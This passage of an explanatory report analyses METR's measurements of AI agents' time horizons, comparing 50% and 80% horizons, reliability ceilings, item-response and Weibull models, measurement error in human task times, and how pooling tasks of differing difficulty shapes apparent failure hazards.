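where G is an ordinary success curve that starts at 1 and c is the agent's scale. This too is a mixture, in which a share 1 − r of attempts is bound to fail and the rest follow G. The horizon at success rate p is the length at which G(t/c) equals p/r. For a constant hazard, this gives T_p = c × ln(r/p).

If all agents have the same ceiling, the horizon at any success rate below it is still a fixed multiple of c, so the trends are parallel. There are no horizons above the ceiling. For example, an agent with a 90% ceiling has no 95% horizon, because it succeeds less than 95% of the time even on one-second tasks. METR's January note describes an extreme case in which broken or mislabelled tasks limit every model to a 98% success rate, so all 99% horizons are zero.

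If the ceiling rises from one agent to the next, the 80% horizon gets proportionally closer to the 50% horizon. Suppose the ceiling rises from 90% to 98% while the scale doubles from one hour to two, again with a constant hazard. The 80% horizon grows 3.4-fold, from 7 minutes to 24, while the 50% horizon grows 2.3-fold, from 35 minutes to 81. The 80% horizon gains more because 80% is closer to the ceiling. As tasks get longer, the success rate can fall only 10 percentage points from a 90% ceiling before it reaches 80%, but 18 points from a 98% ceiling.

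| Ceiling r | 85% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T80/T50 with a constant hazard | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.317 | 0.322 |

The effect can happen only once, because the ceiling can't rise above 100%. Raising it from 90% to 100% adds about 0.7 of a doubling to the 80% horizon relative to the 50% horizon. If that happened while the 50% horizon doubled ten times, the 80% horizon would double 10.7 times. The difference would be hard to detect over a trend that long, but obvious over two or three doublings.

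Even a ceiling very close to 100% affects METR's estimates, because the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. A few failures on those tasks count heavily against a steep curve, so the fitted curve is shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. Barry demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

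Barry also refitted the curves with a 99.5% ceiling on the success rate. He took the idea from research that puts people's failure rate on trivial tasks at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100, and he did not consider the exact value carefully. The results in METR's note imply that the ceiling raised Opus 4.6's 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to 77 and lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to a little over 11. On tasks held back from the fitting, the curves predicted success about equally well with and without the ceiling. METR's data therefore don't show whether agents have a ceiling near 99.5%, or whether it has risen over time.

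### Typical and marginal success

If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, "80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean 80% success on a one-hour task of average difficulty or on a one-hour task picked at random. In the LessWrong post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) calls the first "typical" success and the second "marginal" success, and argues that the two give very different 80% horizons.

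Moss reanalysed METR's data with an item-response model, a method used since the 1960s to score students on exams whose questions vary in difficulty. The model assigns each agent an ability, and each task a difficulty and a discrimination, which measures how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. A task's difficulty is a part that rises in proportion to the logarithm of its human time, plus a random part specific to that task.

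The random part of task difficulty was large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, and a task two standard deviations harder is as hard as an average one about 22 times as long. So a ten-minute task could easily be as hard for an agent as an average 47-minute task.

Typical and marginal success are equal at 50%, because tasks harder than average lower the success rate as much as easier ones raise it. At 80%, harder tasks lower the rate more than easier ones raise it, because the agent's chance of success on an average task is already high and has little room to rise. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's model gives a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were too long by about an order of magnitude.

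Such a gap need not affect the trend. If the random part of difficulty has the same distribution at every task length, averaging over it gives a marginal success curve that still depends only on t/c, the task's length relative to the agent's scale. The marginal and typical 80% horizons are then different fixed multiples of c, so both grow at the same rate as the 50% horizon. Moss's forecasts of when agents will reach an 80% horizon of one month, and then of 125 years, illustrate this.

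| Assumed growth of horizons | One month: typical, marginal | Delay | 125 years: typical, marginal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | February 2029, October 2030 | 20 months | December 2032, August 2034 | 20 months |
| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | February 2028, January 2029 | 11 months | February 2030, December 2030 | 10 months |
| Faster than exponential (power law) | April 2028, June 2029 | 14 months | September 2030, September 2031 | 12 months |

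Under exponential growth, the delay is the same at both thresholds, which must be true if a constant factor separates the two horizons. At Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, horizons grow by a factor of about 25 in 20 months. When growth accelerates, they grow by the same factor in less time, so the delay shrinks.

The argument depends on difficulty rising evenly with the logarithm of human time and on the spread of difficulty staying constant. *BRIDGE* (2026), which fitted an item-response model to several benchmarks, also found a linear relationship, but Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. An extreme case shows the effect of a change in spread. Suppose an agent always solves tasks that are, for it, no harder than an average task at its 50% horizon, and never solves harder ones. If one standard deviation of difficulty corresponds to a factor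 of 4.7 in human time, and the random part of difficulty follows a normal distribution, the marginal 80% horizon is 0.27 times the 50% horizon. If the factor for a new agent were only 3, the ratio would be 0.40, and the 80% horizon would grow 2.9-fold while the 50% horizon doubled.

That ratio of 0.27 is close to the ratio of one quarter that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Differences between tasks could therefore explain the gap between the two horizons even if agents behaved deterministically. This is one reason why the shape of the success curve is such weak evidence about the hazard within a task.

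Commenting on Moss's post, Thomas Kwa of METR disputed the claim that METR reports typical success. METR fits its curve to all runs on all tasks, so the unusually hard tasks of each length already lower it. METR never calculates an average difficulty for each length, which a typical horizon would require. For what Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, whereas Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for typical success and 5 for marginal success. Kwa did not know why the marginal figure was so low. He expected a better analysis to raise METR's 80% horizons, because errors in the human times make the fitted curve shallower than it should be.

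Barry agreed with Moss that marginal success is the right quantity, and with Kwa that METR's fit already comes close to it. Barry's own Bayesian model, which also averages over task difficulty, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. Some of the difference probably came from his selection of data, since his 50% horizons were often longer too, and most of his results lay within METR's margins of error. He suspected that Moss had overestimated the spread of difficulty by treating researchers' guesses of how long tasks take people as if they were measured times. Barry had heard that only about 60% of such guesses fall within a factor of three of the measured time. His model calculated horizons only from tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

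Moss conceded that describing METR's horizons as typical had been wrong, but did not see how METR's curve could capture marginal success without explicitly averaging over task difficulty. A standard argument supports Kwa and Barry on this point. If the true curve is close to logistic, a regression of passes and fails on task length estimates the average success rate at each length, which is what marginal success means. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon the same way and average over task difficulty to calculate it.

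Moss also defended the low marginal figures on the grounds that a sizeable share of tasks are as hard as average tasks about 22 times longer. But difficulty alone would separate the typical and marginal 80% horizons by a factor of 22 only if about a fifth of all tasks were that much harder than average. If the random part of difficulty follows a normal distribution, only about 2% are that hard. Much of the gap must then come from something else in the model, perhaps tasks with low discrimination, on which even a strong agent's success is uncertain.

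Moss added that the low figures are right only if METR's human times are accurate. If they aren't, the model would have to include errors in those times, and with only one published time per task, the answer would depend mostly on prior assumptions. Moss thought 80% horizons in general already depended mostly on such assumptions. Korenblit, a data science student, has since used METR's individual timings to build a model that includes errors in the human times, but reported no 80% horizons from it.

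## How strong is the evidence that the 50% and 80% horizons grow in parallel?

The evidence is fairly strong for agents released until late 2025 and uncertain for the leading agents since then. METR's two trend lines are weaker evidence than they seem, because both come from the same fitted curves. Studies that compare the shapes of agents' success curves provide better evidence, and they find little difference between agents. But three leading agents released between December 2025 and February 2026 have flatter curves, so their 50% horizons exceed their 80% horizons by a larger factor than earlier agents' did. Measurement error could explain much of that change.

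### Two horizons from one curve

METR models an agent's chance of completing a task with human time t as

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T50)^β).

For each agent separately, the fit finds the values of T50 and β that make the agent's record of passes and fails most likely. Tasks from the same family resemble one another, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. On this log-logistic curve, the 80% horizon is

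T80 = T50 × 4^(−1/β).

The 80% horizon lies 2/β doublings below the 50% horizon. The gap is two doublings if β is 1, and two and a half if β is 0.8. The two trend lines are parallel if 1/β has no trend over time, so the close match between METR's doubling times means that the fitted curves did not become steadily steeper or flatter between 2019 and early 2025. The match is not a second, independent measurement of how fast agents improve.

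In his January note for METR, Thomas Kwa cautioned that the horizons are not fully independent, because no part of the logistic curve they come from can move on its own. On such a curve, the 20% horizon is always as many doublings above the 50% horizon as the 80% horizon is below it. If an agent improves only on long tasks that it rarely solves, the whole curve flattens and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the agent has not become worse at any task.

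Results on a few long tasks can affect both horizons, because both are read from the same fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours. Its fitted 50% horizon is still only 59 minutes, because it solved none of the six tasks between two and four hours, and those failures pulled the curve down at shorter lengths too. They also helped determine its 80% horizon of 15 minutes, though the failed tasks were far longer than that.

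Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, a spline that can bend in several places but never rises with task length. But he thought METR had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. A slower method would also be a burden because METR's analysis already involves about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly to calculate confidence intervals.

### Comparing growth rates and comparing ratios

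In a revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reported doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days) and 204 days for the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon therefore grew slightly faster than the 50% horizon, whereas in the original version it had grown very slightly more slowly. The researchers considered the three-day gap within the margin of error, and it would change the ratio between the horizons by only 11% over six years.

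That margin is roughly 19% either way for the 50% doubling time, which is wide enough that anyone comparing the two doubling times and their separate margins could easily miss a large divergence. Suppose that the 50% horizon doubles every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 252 days, which is 19% longer. If both figures had a 19% margin, the intervals would run from about 172 to 252 days and from about 204 to 300 days, and would overlap between 204 and 252 days. Over six years, though, the 50% horizon would double 10.3 times and the 80% horizon only 8.7 times, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would shrink 3.1-fold, for example from 0.25 to 0.08.

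A better test is to calculate the ratio of the two horizons for each agent and look for a trend. An agent's two horizons share many errors, such as those from a set of tasks that happens to be unusually hard for its length, and these largely cancel in the ratio. Kwa and colleagues similarly trust the growth trend across agents more than any single horizon, because all agents attempt the same tasks and the errors in their estimated horizons are therefore highly correlated.

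To put a margin of error on the trend in the ratio, one would draw a random sample of tasks, refit every agent's curve to that sample, calculate the trend in 1/β, and repeat many times. METR usually resamples tasks separately for each agent, so its published intervals don't show how uncertain the trend in the ratio is.

Taking the ratio of the two horizons removes errors that move both together, but it leaves errors in the slope, which change the gap between them.

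Even so, the ratios in the revised paper suggest that the two horizons diverged little, if at all, up to early 2025. Kwa and colleagues describe the 80% horizons as four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to values of 1/β between 1.0 and 1.3. Even if the ratio had drifted steadily from one end of this range to the other, the growth of the two horizons would have differed by only 0.6 of a doubling, while both doubled about ten times.

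### Evidence for a common shape

Success curves of the same shape give parallel horizons, so researchers can also check for parallel growth by comparing the curves' shapes, without drawing trend lines.

In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to each model's results in METR's data. The shape κ was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, so the hazard of the success curve falls as tasks get longer. He found no correlation between κ and model size, and only a weak relation between κ and overall accuracy. But the scale improved greatly, and the leading models' hazards were orders of magnitude lower than those of the oldest models. The accelerated failure time (AFT) model requires this pattern. Ord read the results the same way in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describing the values of κ as clustered around 0.6, with little change as models improved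 over the years.

Within Hamilton's range for AI models, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon can still vary almost twofold, from 0.15 at a κ of 0.6 to 0.28 at a κ of 0.9. For people he found a κ of 0.37, which implies an 80% horizon about one twentieth as long as the 50% horizon. METR's tasks therefore don't produce a κ in the AI range for everyone who attempts them, although the human figure comes from pooling people of different ability, which flattens the curve.

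Hamilton cautioned that he was estimating two correlated parameters from limited data, and that the older models failed so early that the shapes of their curves are hard to determine. The Weibull curve he chose fitted better than the logistic for seven models and worse for another seven, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. He reran the analysis with METR's newer data in early February 2026 and found no real change, but METR had not yet measured Claude Opus 4.6.

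A stronger test is whether knowing an agent's own slope helps predict its results on new tasks. In his March 2026 note for METR, Barry removed one task family at a time, fitted the curves to the remaining tasks, and predicted how each agent would do on the missing family. He compared METR's usual method, which gives each agent its own slope, with about ten alternatives. A logistic curve with one slope for all agents predicted best on both of his measures of error. He had started by moving each agent's slope partway towards the average, and the predictions kept improving the further he moved them.

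Nguyen and Fithian replicated the result with a different procedure. They split METR's 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways and weighted the tasks in three ways. The shared slope did better than separate slopes in eleven of the twelve comparisons.

One of the four scores directly measures the quality of the 80% horizons. Each failure on a task shorter than an agent's predicted 80% horizon adds a penalty of 0.8 points, and each success on a longer task adds 0.2. The expected penalty is lowest when the predicted horizon is the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. The shared slope did better on this score under all three weightings. Across all four scores, it did worse only on the equivalent score for the 50% horizon, when every task had equal weight.

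The model with a shared slope is an accelerated failure time (AFT) model, because each agent's success rate depends only on a task's length relative to the agent's 50% horizon. Under this model, Barry's results for Opus 4.6 imply that every agent's 80% horizon is about 0.19 times its 50% horizon. The model's success is evidence for parallel growth, but the 80% horizons it produces are not, because the shared slope forces them to grow in parallel with the 50% horizons.

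A shared slope can predict well even if the agents' true slopes differ. Giving each agent its own slope improves predictions only if the true differences between agents are larger than the errors in estimating them. With about 230 tasks, those errors are considerable, and Barry concluded that separate slopes add more noise than useful information. Both comparisons also average over all the agents (26 in Nguyen and Fithian's), so a shared slope could still predict better overall if the slope had changed only for the newest few.

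*How to game the METR plot* had earlier reached a related result with a cruder method. It reproduced the exponential trend in the 50% horizon using only models' overall accuracy on METR's tasks and one constant slope for all models. A METR employee replied that the trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve. The lengths of METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and models' scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate. That supports the 50% trend but is little evidence for the 80% trend, because a constant slope fixes the ratio between the two horizons in advance.

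### Flatter curves among the newest agents

Zhao fitted a separate logistic curve to each agent and published the slopes. The table shows the ten agents with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes on METR's current, larger task suite. The 80% horizons and ratios follow from Zhao's figures. The last column gives the ratio on the original suite for the agents Zhao also analysed there.

| Agent | T50 (minutes) | 1/β | T80 (minutes) | T80/T50 | T80/T50, original suite |
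|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100 | 1.15 | 20 | 0.20 | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | 1.05 | 23 | 0.23 | |
| o3 | 188 | 1.11 | 41 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 218 | 0.99 | 55 | 0.25 | |
| GPT-5 | 241 | 1.26 | 42 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 294 | 1.25 | 52 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 336 | 1.16 | 68 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 465 | 1.44 | 63 | 0.14 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 664 | 1.65 | 68 | 0.10 | |
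| GPT-5.2 | 1,029 | 1.50 | 129 | 0.13 | |

From Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 6.6-fold and the 80% horizon about 3.3-fold, which halved the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. Growth was close to parallel between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, at 2.9-fold for the 50% horizon and 2.6-fold for the 80% horizon. Most of the divergence came between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, when the 50% horizon more than doubled and the 80% horizon grew by only 30%.

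OpenAI's models show a milder version of the same change. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the 50% horizon grew 4.3-fold and the 80% horizon 3.1-fold. The three newest agents in the table, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6, have the three lowest ratios, averaging about 0.12, compared with about 0.21 for the other seven.

In the LessWrong thread *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a commenter found the results for recent models strange because the 50% and 80% horizons had historically moved in lockstep. METR still describes the two trends as very similar.

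Zhao's slopes are limited evidence because he reports no margins of error for them, since he was studying repeated runs of the same task and needed the slopes only as a first step. His method also differs from METR's. GPT-5.2 has the longest 50% horizon in his fits, at about 17 hours, whereas METR ranked Opus 4.6 first in March 2026. However, METR's fit for Opus 4.6 gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which is almost the same ratio as in Zhao's fit.

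The slope also depends heavily on the tasks. GPT-5's ratio is 0.29 on the original suite and 0.17 on the current one. The corresponding values of 1/β differ by 0.36, nearly as much as those of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the current suite (0.40). All four agents that appear in both analyses have a lower ratio on the current suite. Ratios are therefore comparable only within one suite. Combining older agents' results on the original suite with newer agents' results on the current one would show a decline that came partly from the change of tasks.

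Opus 4.5 had already puzzled Ord in February, when METR's results showed it with an outstanding 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. Ord expected Hamilton's analysis to give it a low κ, close to the human value, which would have explained the discrepancy. Instead, the analysis gave it a κ similar to other AI agents' and a scale similar to people's. Ord did not know why and suspected noise.

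Opus 4.5's low ratio may be partly due to an error that made METR's fitted curves too flat, which METR corrected a month later. Zhao's fits don't have that error, and in them Opus 4.5's slope is unremarkable. Its 1/β is almost identical to GPT-5's on the current suite and is in the middle of the five leading agents' values on the original suite. Hamilton also found nothing unusual in the shape of Opus 4.5's curve. The error doesn't explain Opus 4.6's low ratio, which remains after the correction.

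### Could measurement error explain the change?

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its regularisation, a technique that keeps estimates from becoming extreme by penalising large values. METR's software penalised the square of the slope, which made the fitted curves flatter than the data warranted. According to Barry's note for METR, the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons, especially for earlier models. The first change slows the measured growth of the 50% horizon and the second slows that of the 80% horizon, so the effect on the difference between the two growth rates isn't obvious. The original doubling times of 212 and 213 days predate the correction.

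Stray failures on easy tasks also flatten the fitted curve, and this effect grows as agents improve. With a slope of 1, the logistic curve predicts that an agent with a one-hour horizon will fail 1.6% of one-minute tasks, and that an agent with a 12-hour horizon will fail only 0.14% of them. If both agents actually fail 1%, the weaker agent fails less often than predicted, but the stronger one fails about seven times as often as predicted, so the fit flattens its curve. A constant rate of careless mistakes can therefore make the fitted ratio fall from one generation of agents to the next, even if the true ratio stays the same.

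In Barry's experiment, counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6 raised its ratio from 0.10 to over 0.22. He also tried other curves and fitting methods. Across recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

One of his alternatives, local regression, points the other way. It estimates the success rate at each task length mainly from tasks of similar length, so failures on one-minute tasks have much less influence on the estimate at one hour. It gave Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, almost the same as METR's curve did. The model's 80% horizon may therefore really be that short, in which case any error would be mainly in the 50% horizon.

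Errors in the human times are another likely cause. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. If a task listed at one hour really takes three, agents will fail it more often than they would a true one-hour task, which makes the 80% horizon too short. The 50% horizon of the strongest agents comes out too long, because the tasks with the longest listed times are the most likely to have overestimated times, and agents that solve them get too much credit.

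A simple check is to treat every task listed at more than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15% and has less effect on their 80% horizons. Barry used a more ambitious method, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). He added random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed as the error grew, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons with no error. The adjustment made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, but it raised 80% horizons for models of all generations. For leading models, he estimated a likely reduction of about 30% in the 50% horizon (possibly 0 to 60%) and a likely increase of about 20% in the 80% horizon (possibly 0 to 50%).

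SIMEX results are very uncertain. Adding as much error as Barry thought the data already contained sometimes left Opus 4.6's 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. Zhao's more basic objection is that SIMEX assumes the listed times scatter randomly around the true ones. If the true times instead scatter around the listed ones, as could happen with researchers' estimates, the method corrects for a bias that isn't there, and this can't be detected from its output.

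The next table shows how Opus 4.6's two horizons depend on these choices. The figures come from Barry's note or follow from its percentages, so the ratios are approximate.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | T50 | T80 | T80/T50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected fit | 12 h | 70 min | 0.10 |
| Weibull curve | 11 h 10 min | 68 min | 0.10 |
| 99.5% reliability ceiling | 11 h 15 min | 77 min | 0.11 |
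| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 51 min | 0.12 |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 76 min | 0.17 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors | 5 h 20 min | 61 min | 0.19 |
| 99.5% ceiling, adjusted for errors | 7 h 4 min | 85 min | 0.20 |
| One slope for all agents | 8 h 20 min | 96 min | 0.19 (same for all agents) |

A Weibull curve gives the same low ratio as the logistic curve, so the choice of curve doesn't explain it. The Weibull fit implies a κ of about 0.5, just below the range Hamilton found for earlier leading models. Leaving out all public tasks shortens both horizons but barely changes the ratio, so the model's exceptional scores on the public RE-Bench problems aren't the main cause either.

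Adjusting for errors in human times makes the most difference. Together with a reliability ceiling, it raises Opus 4.6's ratio to 0.20, the same as Opus 4's in Zhao's unadjusted figures. But the adjustment would raise Opus 4's ratio too. If Opus 4's 80% horizon rose by 20%, Barry's typical figure, and its 50% horizon stayed the same, its ratio would be 0.24. With the adjustment but no ceiling, Opus 4.6's ratio is 0.17. On this rough comparison, the ratio fell by about a third between the two models instead of by half.

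Chance could account for the rest, because METR has so few long tasks. Its suite contains about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian report that the human times for 29% of them are expert estimates rather than measurements. Ajeya Cotra of METR notes that such estimates are more common among the long tasks. Her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 68 minutes, so the ratio between its two horizons would match Opus 4's if its 50% horizon were 5.5 hours. That is only just inside the interval, but the 80% horizon is also uncertain, which makes an unchanged ratio somewhat easier to reconcile with the data.

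The low ratios of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex make chance alone a less likely explanation, but they are not independent confirmation because all three agents attempted the same few long tasks. If some of these tasks are easier than their listed human times suggest, every agent strong enough to solve them will have a curve that is too flat.

Later agents have not settled the question. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It also listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the models for which it had no horizons. Calculating the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon requires both, and the 50% horizon becomes too long to measure reliably first. At a ratio between 0.1 and 0.2, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of four to eight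 hours, well within the range of METR's tasks.

METR has since extended its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new plot includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Longer tasks should make the 50% horizons of strong agents easier to measure. However, the human times for the new tasks are estimates, and errors in such estimates were already a problem in the old suite. Models are also weaker on work that requires judgement. If such work is more common among the longest tasks, agents' success rates will fall more steeply with task length than before, and the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon will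 rise even if the agents have not changed. A fair test of whether the two horizons have diverged would therefore have to run older and newer agents on the same new tasks.

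## Can parallel trends show whether failure becomes more or less likely during a task?

Parallel trends cannot show whether failure becomes more or less likely during a task, because they are compatible with a risk of failure that falls, stays constant or rises as the agent works. They show that success curves keep their shape from agent to agent, but that shape can come from what happens within each task or from differences between tasks. Repeated runs of the same task help to separate these explanations. In METR's data, repeated runs suggest that the risk rises during a task, unless long tasks are harder from the start.

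### Ord's change of view

When Ord proposed a constant hazard in 2025, he took it as a sign that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. In February 2026, he changed his mind and concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on. He was persuaded because Hamilton's Weibull curves had a κ below 1 for every model, so all the models departed from a constant hazard in the same direction, and by a statistically significant amount. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since the exponential, which has a constant hazard, is a special case of the Weibull and so can never fit better.

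But κ describes a curve drawn across many tasks, so it can be below 1 even if the agent's risk of failing per minute doesn't fall during any single task. Ord wrote in a footnote to his 2025 paper that some tasks are probably harder per minute than others, and that averaging tasks with different constant hazards produces a curve whose hazard falls. His February post doesn't mention this.

Two later papers, Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* and an anonymous submission to the machine learning conference ICLR 2027, attribute the declining hazard to differences in difficulty between tasks. The decline is described in the title of the ICLR submission as "a pooling artefact". If the papers are right, the consistency that persuaded Ord is unsurprising, because all the models attempted largely the same tasks and the same differences in difficulty would flatten every model's curve.

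### How pooling makes a hazard fall

The average risk in a group can fall over time even if no member's risk does. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of people released from prison, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. Each person's risk may still be constant, because the people most likely to reoffend return to prison soonest, and those still free are increasingly people who were unlikely to reoffend from the start.

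Their simplest calculation has two groups with constant hazards of 0.06 and 0.01, and the riskier group starts with 80% of the members. The table applies these numbers to an agent that faces a 6% risk of failure per minute of human time on hard tasks and 1% on easy ones.

| Human time | Hard tasks' share of attempts that have not failed | Pooled hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 80% | 5.0% |
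| 25 minutes | 53% | 3.7% |
| 50 minutes | 25% | 2.2% |
| 75 minutes | 9% | 1.4% |

The same arithmetic applies to METR's success curves, even though METR doesn't follow attempts from minute to minute. On 75-minute tasks, this agent would succeed on 1% of the hard ones and 47% of the easy ones. Nearly all its successes would come from easy tasks, where an extra minute adds only a 1% risk of failure. The success curve therefore flattens at long task lengths.

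Pooling can even make a rising hazard appear to fall. In another of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, 95% of a population has a steadily rising hazard and the other 5% is immune. The pooled hazard climbs to just over 6%, then drops to about 1% as immune members come to make up most of the survivors. Divorce rates also rise and then fall with the length of a marriage, but Vaupel and Yashin point out that this need not mean any individual marriage is most likely to end after a few years.

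They advise researchers to suspect hidden differences when a group's trend conflicts with what is known about the individuals in it. For AI agents, these differences can be seen directly. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same task give the same result far more often than they would if only task length mattered.

Pooling easy and hard tasks has also misled researchers about how the length of an agent's run relates to failure. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 9,374 agent runs and found that the widely reported link between longer runs and failure reverses when one controls for task difficulty. They measured the length of the agent's run, not how long the task takes a human, so the result doesn't apply directly to METR's curves.

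### What a success curve leaves open

Zhao worked out exactly how much a success curve reveals about the hazard within a task. In his model, an agent's probability of completing task i, which takes a person t minutes, is

p_i = exp(−Z_i (t/s)^k).

Z_i is the frailty of task i, or how hard it is for its length, s is the agent's scale, and k is the within-task shape. The hazard falls during a task if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The success curve S(t) is the average of p_i over all tasks of length t. The model assumes that frailty has the same distribution at every length.

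Zhao first shows that any log-logistic success curve with a slope β of at most 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard. For example, suppose the hazard λ follows an exponential distribution across tasks, with mean 1/T50. The average of exp(−λt) is then exactly 1/(1 + t/T50), which is the log-logistic curve with β = 1. For an agent with a 59-minute horizon, the mean hazard would be 1.7% per minute, with a tenth of tasks above 3.9% and another tenth below 0.18%. The hazard of the pooled curve would halve over the first 59 minutes, even though the hazard within each task stayed constant.

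The second result covers every other within-task shape. Tasks with shape k can produce a log-logistic curve with slope β if and only if k is at least β. Mixing tasks of different difficulty can only flatten a curve, so each task's own curve must be at least as steep as the pooled one. The shape k has no upper limit, because a wide enough spread of difficulty can flatten curves of any steepness. In the extreme case, differences between tasks account for the whole decline in the success curve.

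Weibull curves have the same bound. Their k must be at least κ, so a κ of 0.6 shows only that k is 0.6 or more. To illustrate this, Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted κ was 0.53, slightly lower than the 0.6 that Ord took as typical of AI agents.

The horizon ratio T80/T50 gives a quick check on which hazards are possible. It equals 4^(−1/β), so it is below one quarter exactly when β is below 1. In that case, the hazard could be falling, constant or rising. At one quarter, it could be constant or rising, and above one quarter it could only be rising. In Zhao's fits, nine of the ten leading agents on METR's current suite are below one quarter. On the original suite, o3 and GPT-5 are slightly above it, at 0.27 and 0.29, which in this model would require a rising hazard. Without margins of error for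 the slopes, these two small differences are weak evidence of a rising hazard.

Parallel trends don't narrow the possibilities further. In Zhao's model, the success curve depends on human time only through t/s, so if agents differ only in the scale s, horizons at all success rates grow in parallel, whatever the value of k. The trends could also be parallel if k changed. Suppose an older agent has k = 0.8 and a newer one has k = 2, but differences between tasks flatten both success curves to β = 0.8. Every horizon would grow by the same factor, even though the hazard within a task had changed from falling to rising.

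Zhao's model also suggests that the trends could be parallel simply because METR gives every agent much the same tasks. If most of a curve's flatness comes from differences between tasks, this similarity could keep the curve's shape the same across agents. The steady horizon ratio would then reflect a stable spread of difficulty in METR's suite and reveal little about how agents fail.

### What repeated runs add

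Running an agent twice on the same task provides the missing information. If the two runs are independent apart from sharing the task, the probability that both succeed is p_i². Squaring doubles the exponent in Zhao's formula, which has the same effect as multiplying t by 2^(1/k):

p_i² = exp(−2Z_i (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z_i (2^(1/k) t/s)^k).

Averaging over tasks gives S(2^(1/k) t), the ordinary success rate on tasks 2^(1/k) times as long.

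With a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the multiplier is 2. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two one-hour runs are safer than one two-hour run and the multiplier is below 2. If the hazard falls, the multiplier is above 2.

If β is 0.8 and the task length equals the agent's 50% horizon, the probability that two runs both succeed is 1/(1 + 2^(0.8/k)).

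| Within-task shape k | Hazard during a task | Both runs succeed | Second run succeeds if the first did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falls | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | constant | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 2 | rises | 0.43 | 0.86 |

The single-run success curve is identical in all three cases. If the agent solved each task either every time or never, two runs of the same task would both succeed half the time. When runs of the same task agree more often, more of the curve's flatness must come from differences between tasks, and the curve for each individual task must be steeper.

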